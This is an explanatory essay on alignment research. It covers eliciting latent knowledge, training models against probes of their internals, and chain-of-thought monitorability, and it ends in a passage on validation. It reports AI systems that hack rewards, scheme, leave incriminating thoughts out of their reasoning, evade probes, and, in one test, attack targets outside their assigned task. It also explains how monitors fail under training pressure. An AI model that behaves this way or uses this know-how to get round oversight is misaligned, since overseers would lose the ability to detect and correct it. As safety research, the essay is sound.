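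In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) held a contest for new strategies. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, though most submissions explored approaches ARC had already considered, according to its *ELK prize results*. One prize went to the idea of penalizing sudden changes in a reporter's answers. In the example, a fake screen goes up in front of the camera faster in each of a series of thefts, until the change falls between two frames. Asked whether the stolen object is still there, the direct translator answers "no" throughout, but the human simulator switches abruptly to "yes". The counterexample is a predictor that stores its beliefs as sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely changes its internal state but reverses the fact, so the honest answers would also change suddenly.

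### Concepts that do not match

The penalties assume that a correct dictionary exists. Christiano and colleagues call the problem of finding it ontology identification, where an ontology is the set of concepts a person or model uses to describe the world. In 2021, they didn't know whether this problem was 5% or 50% of what remained to be solved.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" narrows the problem by asking only for answers that anyone who understood the situation would find unambiguous. A predictor might represent a room as constantly changing physical fields, with nothing that corresponds to a chair. When someone asks whether this is the chair they sat on a minute ago, the reporter should still answer "yes" if nobody has touched it and "no" if somebody has swapped it for a copy. It doesn't have to settle how many parts a carpenter can replace before it becomes a different chair.

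Even the narrow version might require a very complicated translation. Interpretability researchers could look for the part of the network that represents the diamond, and if it were a single neuron, they could simply read it. But if the translation is more complicated than the predictor itself, a reporter is flexible enough to produce the structure people hope to find even if the predictor doesn't contain it. Researchers would then need a rule for choosing between interpretations, and Christiano and colleagues thought that a rule good enough for this would solve the whole problem. How simple the translation is in real networks is partly an empirical question. Later experiments have approached it by trying to read truth directly from activations.

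### Optimizing against the reporter

A reporter that is right about almost every plan can still provide a bad reward, because a search for high scores also finds the reporter's mistakes. Suppose a planner considers a million plans, 10,000 of which tamper convincingly, and the reporter catches 99.9% of those but misses ten. A plan that actually protects the diamond might have a 95% chance of success, since thieves sometimes get past good security. If the reporter gives each of the ten missed plans a 99% chance of keeping the diamond safe, the planner will choose one of them. The report mentions this danger in its rigged camera example, where the system might choose that kind of tampering because no other kind makes the reporter answer "yes".

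If asked to use a powerful AI at short notice, Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters with different penalties and data, and reject a plan if any of them reported tampering. Adding a second reporter whose errors were independent of the first's would reduce the expected number of bad plans that get through from 10 to 0.01. But if both are human simulators, they imitate the same people and miss the same plans, so the second adds almost nothing. Rejecting a plan on a single warning also stops making sense if training gives reporters a reason to raise false alarms, by rewarding them for alarming answers or for disagreeing with one another.

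It also matters which network the reward changes. In the vault, the predictor is trained on footage, which favors representing tampering accurately whatever the planner does. If a single network both chooses actions and produces the activations the reporter reads, training on the reporter's answers can change those activations along with the actions.

### Facts and motives

A more basic limitation for addressing scheming is that the reporter answers questions about the world. Christiano and colleagues chose such questions deliberately, because whether the diamond is in the vault is much clearer than what an AI is "trying" to do. But a scheming policy may protect the diamond throughout training to steal it later. A perfect direct translator would then report after every episode that the diamond is in the vault, as it would for an aligned policy, so both policies would earn the same reward.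 The reporter therefore removes only the incentive to deceive people about what happens during training.

The report acknowledges that a policy trained on a perfect reward might still be deceptively aligned and seek power once deployed. Christiano and colleagues expected a solution for reporters to carry over to policies, because in both cases training has to favor an honest candidate over a dishonest one with the same loss. This is a reasonable research bet, but a penalty that works for reporters might not work for policies. For example, the penalties on late activations and on working with many predictors depend on the reporter reading another network. The report also suggests extracting what a capable agent knows in a form people could use themselves, so that nobody would have to deploy the agent.

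An overseer can turn some questions about motives into questions about events, such as whether the diamond will still be in the vault a year after the developers switch off their monitoring. If the predictor models the policy well enough to foresee a theft, a direct translator will report it. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, which Jacob Hilton posted in October 2024, describes a related hope of checking whether a model's beliefs are consistent with its actions being helpful. The overseer still has to ask about the right event, and the predictor has to foresee how the policy will behave in unfamiliar circumstances.

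The reporter might itself be a schemer. If it can reason about how to achieve a low loss, it may recognize inputs that could never have appeared in its training and answer differently on them. Christiano and colleagues thought their combination of practical methods might well work in straightforward cases, but that without further research it would almost certainly fail for large models that carry out optimization of their own.

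### What ARC has pursued since

In 2021, Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that the problem can be solved even in the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. By the time of Hilton's overview, ARC had dropped most of the report's strategies and turned to heuristic explanations, which are mathematical accounts of why a network behaves as it does. They would be less strict than proofs, and a computer could find them automatically.

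The overview says such explanations might help with two problems. The first is keeping a model aligned on unfamiliar inputs, where scheming is the standard example of failure. For this, ARC studies how to estimate the probability of a rare output without finding an input that causes it. In tests on small language models, a method inspired by heuristic explanations did better than simple random sampling but no better than searching for inputs that trigger the output. The second problem is eliciting latent knowledge. ARC's main hope here is mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag an answer produced in an abnormal way, such as a "yes" caused by a recording instead of a diamond.

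A commenter on the overview objected that no results yet justified basing the whole agenda on one kind of explanation. ARC did not claim to fully rebut this in its reply, and conceded that it had focused too much on specific formal requirements. ARC described its attempt to do better than random sampling as part of this work in a statement on the Longterm Wiki, but still referred readers to the 2021 report for its wider agenda.

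The problem has been hard to turn into experiments. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) calls the idea philosophically sensible but reports difficulty thinking of concrete tests on current models. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) takes a practical approach for language models, in which developers vary the quality of oversight during training and tell the model how good it is. In deployment, they can then ask for the behavior that an ideal evaluator would want. Like the first reporter, this method relies on generalization. A model that has learned what increasingly careful people would believe could fit the same training data as one that has learned to use everything it knows.

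## The case for letting internal scores shape training

A developer who rewards only outputs can specify what a model should do but not why it does it. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, a post from March 2026, calls this the central reason to distrust current alignment methods. It proposes letting measurements of the model's internals influence training. The usual objection is that training against a monitor teaches a model to evade it.

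Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, says he doesn't know whether training on model internals would do more good than harm in frontier models, but thinks it would be a clear mistake not to find out (*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, 2026). Safe models have to behave well in strange situations where nobody can specify good behavior exactly. Internals may make it easier to state some requirements, such as that the model acted for the right reasons, or that it didn't behave well only because it knew someone was watching.

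Nanda also thinks critics apply an uneven standard. All training optimizes some proxy for what developers want, and he sees "no fundamental reason behaviour should be fine and internals should be forbidden". Critics want to save interpretability for auditing finished models, but he doubts that it is good enough for that yet, and says he knows of no lie detector he trusts. A detector too unreliable for an audit may still work as a source of reward, because a reward can push training in the right direction on average even if it is wrong fairly often.

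### How a score reaches the weights

The risk depends on how the score enters training. An attached score is part of the loss, so training calculates how each weight affects the score and changes the weights to lower it. If a linear probe computes 3h₁ + h₂ from two activations, the update pushes h₁ down three times as hard as h₂, whether or not this makes the model more honest. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* predicts that training on an attached score will fail because shifting a few activations is much easier than changing a complicated behavior spread across the network.

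A detached score changes only the reward. In the policy gradient, the developer replaces the reward R(y) with R(y) − λs, where s is the probe's score and λ sets the size of the penalty. The score then affects how strongly training reinforces each sampled output, but it doesn't indicate which activations would have lowered it.

Nanda worries more about developers who retrain the probe every 100 steps or so. If they keep the probe frozen, they can probably fit a new one after training. If they retrain it regularly, they keep blocking the ways the model has found to evade it, which may eventually produce a model that no probe can read. He concedes that retraining would probably make the method more effective.

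### Why an accurate probe might teach honesty

*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* gives an argument for detached scores. Suppose a model attempts a task 32 times, and an accurate probe flags 16 attempts as reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the grading). Very few of the other 16 will be hacks that fooled the probe, so training mostly reinforces honest attempts.

Whether training eventually favors fooling the probe depends on how much reward undetected cheating gets compared with honest responses. Suppose half of 1,000 responses cheat, and the probe catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the honest ones. Flagged responses get a reward of 0, unflagged honest ones get 0.6 and undetected cheating gets 1. The average reward is 0.31, so training makes both kinds of unflagged response more likely, but 475 of these are honest and only 25 are cheating. Once the flagged responses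 have disappeared, if 95% of the remaining responses are honest and 5% are undetected cheating, the average rises to 0.62. Honest responses are now slightly below average and cheating is 0.38 above it, so training begins to favor fooling the probe. It would not do so if honest responses also got a reward of 1.

The method therefore looks most promising when honesty is easy and doesn't reduce reward. Training is also harder if the model schemes in every episode, because reinforcement learning selects among behaviors the model already produces. There are then no honest episodes to reinforce, and every episode the probe doesn't flag contains scheming it missed. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* concedes that its argument probably fails against a superintelligence that is actively trying to subvert the probe, although it considers subverting the probe much harder than ordinary scheming.

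Imperfect probes have worked in at least one setting. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a review from July 2026, describes an experiment in which models solved programming problems with access to the function that graded their solutions. A penalty from a probe with only about 80% accuracy eliminated reward hacking in every run. The probe worked better than a monitor that knew the right answers but was artificially limited to 90% accuracy, perhaps because the probe detected early signs of hacking. The experimenters also saw signs of evasion in a minority of runs.

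### Features as Rewards

The most detailed demonstration comes from the interpretability company Goodfire. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. They trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open-weight model with 12 billion parameters, on questions that call for long factual answers about subjects such as biology, law and history.

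They first had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, find the checkable claims in Gemma's answers and grade them using web search. They then trained probes on Gemma's activations to reproduce these judgments. These were small attention-based probes, which can combine information from several words. Training then went as follows:

1. One probe locates each factual claim in an answer, and a second estimates the probability that the claim is false.
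2. If that probability is high enough, the model receives the claim in a separate context. It chooses to maintain, retract or correct the claim and writes a suitable response.
3. A third probe scores retractions and a fourth scores corrections. Both imitate Gemini's grades of earlier attempts.
4. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely.

The reward is the probe's score multiplied by two scores that the original Gemma assigns after reading the text, one for legibility and one for staying on topic. If all three run from 0 to 1, a clear correction with a probe score of 0.8 can earn 0.8, while gibberish with a probe score of 0.95 and a legibility score of 0.1 can earn at most 0.095. Correcting a claim is harder than retracting it, so Prasad and colleagues also steered the model toward 60 corrections for every 40 retractions.

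During training, the two reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma, not those of the learning model. The copy processes the text that the learning model writes, so the learning model can raise its reward only by changing that text, not by representing the same text differently.

This protection is also a limitation when the concern is scheming. The frozen copy's activations depend only on the text it reads, so an aligned model and a scheming model that write the same text earn the same reward. The score reflects what the original Gemma represents about a response, not the learning model's reasons for writing it. Features as Rewards thus uses a model's internals to judge outputs better, but the argument from behavioral indistinguishability still applies to it.

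Prasad and colleagues reported that their trained model produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original when they sampled 32 responses for each flagged claim and used the probes to help choose one. Of the 58 percentage points, 10 came from the model making fewer false claims and 13 from retractions and corrections that resolved a false claim. The other 35 came from inserting the retractions and corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The original Gemma, with the same monitoring and insertions but no reinforcement learning, produced roughly 31% fewer hallucinations. About half of the 58% reduction is thus available without training on the probes' scores.

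Of every 100 hallucinations the trained model produced at test time, the monitor missed about 44. Of the roughly 56 it detected, the model corrected about 12, properly retracted 20 and mishandled 24.

The experiment gives good evidence that a model's internals can contain information missing from its written answers. Prasad and colleagues drew up to 256 responses per hallucination from the original Gemma. Choosing the best response with the probes resolved hallucinations nearly 15 percentage points more often than choosing it by Gemma's own written ratings from 1 to 10. The probes also cost less. Using them to compute rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818, compared with an estimated $344,064 for Gemini with web search.

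Prasad and colleagues checked several ways in which the improvement could have been misleading:

- **Fewer claims.** A model can avoid errors by saying less. Without inserted corrections, the trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer and the original made 63.6. With them, the figure fell to 59.1.
- **Worse answers.** Gemini preferred the trained model's answers in 50.9% of 1,000 blind comparisons.
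- **Lost ability.** Scores on ten standard benchmarks barely changed, except for MMLU, which fell from 69.2 to 67.2.
- **Broken probes.** When the reward probes read the trained model's activations instead of the frozen copy's, the responses they selected resolved hallucinations about as often.

The last check is encouraging for monitoring, since the probes still worked after 360 steps of training on their scores, though Prasad and colleagues acknowledged that further optimization might change this. Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so a mistake it makes consistently could go unnoticed throughout the experiment, although the researchers also audited results by hand. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* points out that a model can easily learn to state what it knows and admit ignorance otherwise. Web search can settle whether a claim about history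 is true, but no comparable source of labels exists for a model's hidden motives.

Goodfire has a commercial interest in these results. Its home page, *Understand and debug your AI model*, advertises the 58% figure alongside Silico, a platform for designing and training models. When Goodfire announced a private beta of Silico in July 2026, it described using the platform to reproduce the experiment. Enterprise customers pay $1,000 per seat per month, according to *Thinking in Silico*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer.

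### Choosing what a model learns from its data

Goodfire's larger goal is to control what a model learns from each training example. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026), cofounder Tom McGrath gives the example of training a model on many texts with simple math problems solved in pirate slang. The model gets better at math but also learns to talk like a pirate. Developers currently have to accept both lessons or neither.

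McGrath separates them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into a large set of features, each with its own direction and often a label that people can understand. For a text of T word-pieces, the attribution to feature k is

aₖ = (1/T) Σₜ fₖ(t) · (vₖ · gₜ),

where fₖ(t) is how active the feature is at word-piece t, vₖ is its direction, and gₜ is the gradient that training would send through the activations there. Features with large attributions are those the text would affect most. A developer, or a language model following written principles, could then keep "arithmetic" and discard "pirate speech". McGrath calls this "giving gradient descent a choice".

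The method might let a developer who is training against scheming keep "follow the rule" and discard "a reviewer is watching". That assumes the two have separate, identifiable features, and McGrath says current techniques mostly shape relatively simple behaviors. Simply deleting the pirate directions from the gradient fails because the data still rewards pirate speech, so the model learns to represent it another way. He thinks successful methods must avoid working against what the model learns from the data.

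Concept ablation fine-tuning is an attempt to follow this principle by changing activations during training instead of rewarding a score. If v is a unit vector representing an unwanted concept, the developer replaces each activation vector h with h − (v · h)v, so the model can't use that direction while it learns the task. Training will tend to rebuild the concept elsewhere if the task requires it. But if the task has another solution, the ablation can work as long as that solution is easier to learn than a way around the ablation. Nanda, who worked on the method, reports that it "seems to somewhat work". He expects such techniques to be most useful for shaping how a model generalizes, for example by preventing training on a narrow kind of bad behavior from making the model misaligned in general.

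Preventative steering adds a direction v, which represents an unwanted trait, to the model's activations during training, replacing h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. Because the added vector already supplies the trait, there is less pressure to change the weights to produce it. The developer removes the vector after training. McGrath lists the method among Goodfire's influences but gives no measurements of its effect. Neither technique uses a score that the model could learn to game, but both require the developer to know beforehand which concept to target and where the network represents it.

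McGrath addresses the worry about auditing by proposing to train with one set of interpretability tools and test with another. Training needs tools that take little compute, while a test before deployment can use slower, more thorough ones. He admits that tools built on the same assumptions about how networks represent concepts may fail together, and says any such scheme would need extensive testing before use in a frontier training run.

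### Reward that leaves beliefs alone

*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) argues that human brains already use a version of the method. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if they can't see the friend. Some innate reward must therefore respond to activity inside the brain's learned model of the world.

He thinks this can work because the brain stores and updates beliefs and desires separately. In his simplified picture, desires are a linear function of beliefs, so a thought or plan represented by a vector b has appeal w · b. Reward changes the desires w, while prediction errors change the beliefs b. The belief that a friend is suffering can therefore lower the reward without the reward directly changing the belief. The diamond vault similarly separated the predictor from the planner.

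Language models have no such division, so Byrnes agrees with critics that the straightforward method is almost certainly a very bad idea for these models unless interpretability becomes good enough to detect every bad thought. He considers that unlikely. A commenter suggested applying the probe's updates only to the parameters responsible for desires, but added that such parameters may not exist.

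Byrnes also corrected his argument shortly after publishing it. A system might have one deceptive plan that sets off a probe and another that doesn't. Keeping beliefs separate stops the reward from creating the second plan directly, but if the system happens to try that plan, the reward will make it more common. A plan that partly evades the probe could also earn some reward and lead gradually to one that evades it fully. He still considers the brain-like arrangement much less obviously doomed than the version for language models, though he allows that it might not work at all.

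### How hard it would be to adopt

Nanda expected using internals in frontier training to be "a massive pain", because developers have heavily optimized their training systems and mistakes are expensive. He thought they would do it only if the gains were major and there was serious political will. That difficulty supports his case for doing the research now, since a harmful technique would be unlikely to spread quickly.

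A commenter objected that a developer could simply run the model, apply a probe to its activations and add the result to the reward. Nanda conceded that this version would be only "fairly annoying". The developer would have to apply the probe while the model writes, or process each finished response a second time, but wouldn't have to send gradients through the probe. According to an estimate in another reply, the change would take a few days at most, use trivial memory and computing power, and pose little risk to the rest of the system. Its writer also didn't think regularly retraining the probe would be very difficult.

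The discussion also compared the technique with reward models, which developers have long used to score responses. Many reward models consist of a language model with a linear layer on top, which is essentially a probe on the model's final activations. The $3,818 cost in Features as Rewards suggests that computing power is a minor obstacle, at least for a 12-billion-parameter model. If the objectors are right, engineering costs would do little to stop developers from adopting a harmful version of the technique before anyone has established what it does to the probes.

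## The case for keeping internal signals out of training

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave the standard argument against training on internal signals in *AGI Ruin* (2022). Training against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly favors more aligned thoughts and partly unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. He concluded: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

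Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argued in 2025 for a rule that developers should train only on a model's output, not on what interpretability techniques reveal about how the model produced it. He calls training on what a technique reveals "the Most Forbidden Technique". He thinks it teaches the model to defeat the technique, so developers can no longer tell what the model is doing when they most need to know.

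The argument applies to any detector. In the discussion of *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, Byrnes says the detector could be a linear probe or a team of researchers who stop the model at every step, study its activations for a week, and rate them for scheming from 0 to 10. The researchers would presumably be harder to fool, but if their ratings affected the reward, training would still favor whatever earned a low rating.

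### Two harms

If a model learns to hide its scheming, it is still misaligned, and the developer has lost the tool that would have revealed the misalignment. That loss can outweigh real progress in reducing the misalignment.

Suppose 20 of 100 candidate models are scheming, and a detector flags 80% of schemers and 5% of aligned models. If the developer keeps the detector out of training and discards every flagged model, 4 schemers and 76 aligned models remain, so a model that passes has a 5% chance of being a schemer. Now suppose the developer instead trains all 100 models against the detector, which makes 10 of the schemers honest and teaches the other 10 to set off the detector no more often than an aligned model does. Half as many models are scheming, but a model that passes now has a 10% chance of being a schemer. If every remaining schemer learns to evade the detector this way, training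 has to make 15 of the 20 honest to bring that chance back down to 5%.

The developer might not notice the problem. The detector flagged 20 of the 100 models before this training and flags 5 after it. At its old error rates, the developer would expect 5 flags if none of the models were scheming.

Watching the model's behavior can't replace the lost detector, because a scheming model can behave just like an aligned one. Yudkowsky thinks current methods offer no general way to give a system a particular inner property or verify that it has one.

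However, he doubted that a working detector would achieve much. Learning that a medium-strength AI is planning to kill people wouldn't tell anyone how to build a stronger one that isn't, and a less careful company might go ahead anyway. A detector therefore helps only if developers act on its warnings. Some evidence suggests that safety concerns can slow them down. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it has paused internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

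### When training would produce honesty

Training moves a model toward whichever change lowers the penalty with the least loss of reward. Suppose a model that cheats openly on coding tasks gets a reward of 1 minus a penalty of 0.5 because the detector catches it, for a total of 0.5. Giving up cheating would remove the penalty but reduce its reward by 0.3, to 0.7, because honest solutions fail more often. Cheating in a way the detector misses would also remove the penalty but reduce its reward by some amount c, to 1 − c, because the disguise gets in the way of the work.

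Honesty has the highest reward only if c is greater than 0.3. Raising the penalty from 0.5 to 5 makes the reward for open cheating much lower, but it doesn't change how honesty compares with hidden cheating, because neither sets off the detector.

Even when c is small, training may produce an honest model if the model almost never cheats without being detected. But a long training run can reinforce undetected cheating even when it is rare.

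Scheming is harder to train away than cheating. A scheming model already does what the developer rewards, so it would lose no reward by becoming aligned, and it may lose none by hiding its plans from the detector. Penalizing detected scheming then encourages both changes equally, and the outcome depends on which one training reaches more easily. Training would favor alignment if the model couldn't carry out its plans without thinking about them in a form the detector can read.

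Yudkowsky doubts that honesty learned this way would last. He expects training against a dangerous behavior in a toy setting to produce fairly incoherent local patches, which would almost certainly break in a superintelligence that thinks very different thoughts. Experiments on today's models can't test this prediction directly.

### Evidence from written reasoning

There is reason to expect that a model would find it difficult to hide its reasoning in its chain of thought, at least on hard tasks. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that in a Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models at the time, any long enough series of reasoning steps must pass through the written text. A model that needs such reasoning can't keep all of it out of the text, although it could in principle use words in ways that people can't decode. It can do shorter reasoning without writing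 it down.

Training directly on the chain of thought can still make it less informative. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, an OpenAI researcher described work by a colleague, Bowen Baker, which suggested that using a chain-of-thought monitor as a reward model compromises monitorability. According to OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026), a model rewarded for reasoning that looks aligned may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts while it continues to misbehave. OpenAI says its earlier work showed that this can happen, and that it therefore has a policy against grading chains of thought when it trains reasoning models.

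This is good evidence that training can produce the outcome Yudkowsky described. It doesn't show how much pressure is needed, or how the damage grows as the pressure increases.

### Accidental training on the reasoning

OpenAI and Anthropic have both accidentally let the chain of thought influence rewards. OpenAI built an automated system to look for such errors and found them in some training runs behind GPT-5.4 Thinking, several of its Instant models and two mini models. It found no clear reduction in monitorability, but said it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expected that enough training pressure on the chain of thought would make monitorability worse.

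Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, examined this analysis in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* and mostly agreed with it. Redwood's reviewers had discussed the matter with OpenAI staff, so they were better informed than most outsiders.

Anthropic's errors were more extensive, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026). A technical error exposed the reasoning to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had already exposed the reasoning in a much smaller share of Opus 4.6's episodes, concentrated near the end of training. Anthropic also exposed the reasoning of an earlier model, Opus 4, apparently because it hadn't been clear about whether it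 wanted to avoid this.

Redwood Research thought that inspecting the exact input to the reward function for 100 random episodes would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance that 100 random ones are all clean is about 1 in 4,000. The smaller error affected fewer than one episode in 10,000, so the same inspection would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it. Redwood also suggested an automated test that changes only the chain of thought in an episode and checks whether the reward changes. It estimated that a fairly reliable process for catching such errors would take a couple of person-weeks to build.

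These accidents are weak evidence about how much pressure a model's reasoning can withstand, because nobody trained a matching model without the error, so a small loss of monitorability would be hard to detect. Anthropic's case allows a rough comparison. A commenter on Redwood's post quoted a statement that the error affected only office tasks, computer use through a graphical interface and a small set of science and engineering environments. The commenter wondered whether the model reasons differently in those areas than in software engineering, where the error didn't occur.

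The errors could also affect later models. Developers may use one model's reasoning to start training the next, and Redwood Research warns that the new model could then partly inherit any habit of leaving things out of its reasoning.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reported that the model card describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

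OpenAI measures a model's control over its chain of thought by instructing it to change how it reasons and checking whether it complies. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that, for chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens (word-pieces), Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking. As recently as March 2026, OpenAI published a post called *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*.

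Most of the evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes from tests in which OpenAI told it to try. OpenAI saw no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text, and concludes that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This fits the argument that long reasoning in a Transformer has to pass through the text.

A less informative chain of thought also makes other safety results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as Sol. If those flags depended on reading the model's reasoning, the lower count could reflect either better behavior or less informative reasoning.

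Financial Express reports that in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra completed a simulated attack on targets outside its assigned task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. Astra's chain of thought was still useful in these tests because it often showed that the model had recognized the limits of the task before exceeding them.

OpenAI has a policy against grading its models' chains of thought in training, which it has accidentally broken before. Unless it did so again with Astra, the model's monitorability fell without anyone grading its chain of thought. Keeping the signal out of the reward is therefore not enough to preserve monitorability.

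### What developers do now

OpenAI still aims not to grade chains of thought during reinforcement learning. It evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, and has released datasets and code from these evaluations so that other developers can report the same measurements. It has also added results for several of its older models to those models' system cards.

OpenAI relies heavily on internal signals for monitoring. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes classifiers that read the model's activations at every token it writes. They pass possible problems to more capable automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes and estimates that the system adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitors. The post also describes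 better reward models for discouraging unsafe behavior. Under OpenAI's policy, these should judge what the model does and not its chain of thought.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four independent assessors in November. Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months to assess, among other things, whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers and whether the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be redacted, but it can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable.

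Redwood Research notes that the safety claims in Anthropic's risk report don't depend much on the chain of thought, and that keeping it monitorable wasn't a top priority for the company. The accidents therefore do less damage to Anthropic's own safety argument, but they still give everyone less reason to trust what its models write.

### Whether the pressure is avoidable

One reply to Mowshowitz's rule is that nobody can follow it completely, because training on outputs also changes how the model reasons. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic's models put considerably less of their reasoning into the chain of thought than OpenAI's do. He guesses that training is largely responsible, though he doesn't think the accidents are the main cause. The models don't distinguish sharply between their private reasoning and their answers, so when training penalizes something in an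 answer, they may also stop writing it in their reasoning.

Developers can also train against a monitor without putting its score into the reward, by adjusting training until the monitor stops reporting problems. Redwood Research lists this as one way developers could be badly misled by their own evaluations. OpenAI wants its monitoring to reveal opportunities to improve alignment, which is sensible, but each improvement made this way makes the monitor somewhat less valuable as independent evidence.

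Architecture may matter as much as training. Astra uses looped Transformers, which run activations through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more reasoning before writing anything. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed, mainly because other companies might extend the technique until models' reasoning became completely opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

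These points show that a strict ban can't keep the signal intact forever, but training directly on it could still do further harm. OpenAI found no clear damage after limited accidental grading, while in Baker's work, deliberately using a monitor as a reward appeared to compromise monitorability. The amount and directness of the pressure therefore probably matter.

Another reply is that some feedback loops favor legibility. A commenter on Byrnes's post described a method that improves a model's performance by rewriting its prompt instead of changing its weights. The rewriting favors clear instructions because the model has to understand them. Developers read the finished prompt, then accept it, edit it or start again. Since they give no feedback on alignment until that point, nothing in the process rewards hiding anything from them. The commenter acknowledged that people might not understand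 the prompts of much more capable models.

### Text and activations

Results on written reasoning may not apply to activations. The words in a chain of thought are outputs, so training can directly make an incriminating sentence less likely while leaving the plan behind it unchanged. To evade a probe, the network has to change how it represents a concept while still being able to use it, which may be harder. In the programming experiment where a penalty based on a probe eliminated reward hacking, only a minority of runs showed signs of evasion.

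A commenter on Mowshowitz's post imagined aliens who scan people's brains and execute the disloyal. After ten thousand years, people might have evolved to fool the scanner, but no individual could decide not to have disloyal thoughts. The commenter therefore couldn't see how a model could hide its reasoning unless training had pushed it to. Others replied that models can solve some problems without writing any reasoning, so a model that knows about the monitoring could leave things out. The brain scan is a better analogy for reading activations than for reading a chain of thought, which is more like a diary. This suggests that a probe nobody has trained against could keep working after the written reasoning has become uninformative.

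But activations also lack a protection that text has. Long reasoning in a Transformer has to pass through the text, whereas nothing forces a concept to stay in the direction that a probe reads. As Byrnes points out in a reply to a commenter, if training moves the concept, the model's internal picture of the situation would still be accurate, but the interpretability tool could no longer detect it.

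As models' written reasoning becomes less useful for oversight, developers have more reason to be careful with activations. OpenAI says the Astra results underscore the need for ways to audit alignment beyond the chain of thought, and activations are among the few alternatives. A developer who trains on them now could make them a less reliable replacement for written reasoning.

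## The case for using detectors only to accept or discard models

In March 2025, the AI safety researcher Matt MacDermott argued that validation, which means using a detector only to accept or discard finished models, is fundamentally different from training against the detector.

### Why the same test can give 50% or 10%

Suppose a developer has a long list of ideas for training an aligned model, but only 10% of them work. The developer has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. Of 100 models trained on different ideas, about 10 would be aligned, and 9 of those would pass. Of the 90 misaligned models, 9 would also pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned. Since 18 models in 100 pass, the developer needs about 5.6 training runs to get one model that passes.

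Bayes' rule gives the same answer in terms of odds:

odds(aligned | pass) = odds(aligned) × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned) = (1/9) × (0.9/0.1) = 1.

Suppose the developer instead adds a penalty to the training objective for failing the test. MacDermott assumes that the test is easy to circumvent, so that a very small change to any failing model's weights could make it pass without changing whether it is aligned. Training moves the weights in small steps, so the penalty will probably lead to this kind of change. The 81 misaligned models that would have failed now pass and are still misaligned. All 100 models pass and 10 of them are aligned, so passing gives no evidence of alignment.

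MacDermott compares this to giving a million pounds to someone who speaks French. If you stop strangers and ask them to translate a sentence, the first one who can do it probably speaks French. But if you put up a poster announcing the prize and the sentence, the first person to walk past can look up the translation without speaking French.

The 50% follows from the assumptions, but the 10% is a guess, because nobody can be sure how a penalty changes the course of training. If training with the penalty turned about half of the 81 failing misaligned models into aligned ones, it would also reach 50%, without discarding any runs. Closeness in weight space doesn't determine the outcome either, since a misaligned model may lose more reward by evading the test than it gains by avoiding the penalty.

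The calculation also assumes that the test's error rates stay the same, which is reasonable only if nobody trains against the test. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that a monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it worked when used in training.

### How much selection can achieve

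The result depends heavily on the share of models that are aligned before testing and on whether different tests make the same mistakes. In the table, every test passes 90% of aligned models. The "strong" tests pass 10% of misaligned models and the "weak" ones pass 45%.

| Aligned before testing | Tests a model must pass | Aligned among models that pass | Runs per accepted model |
|---|---|---|---|
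| 10% | One strong test | 50% | 5.6 |
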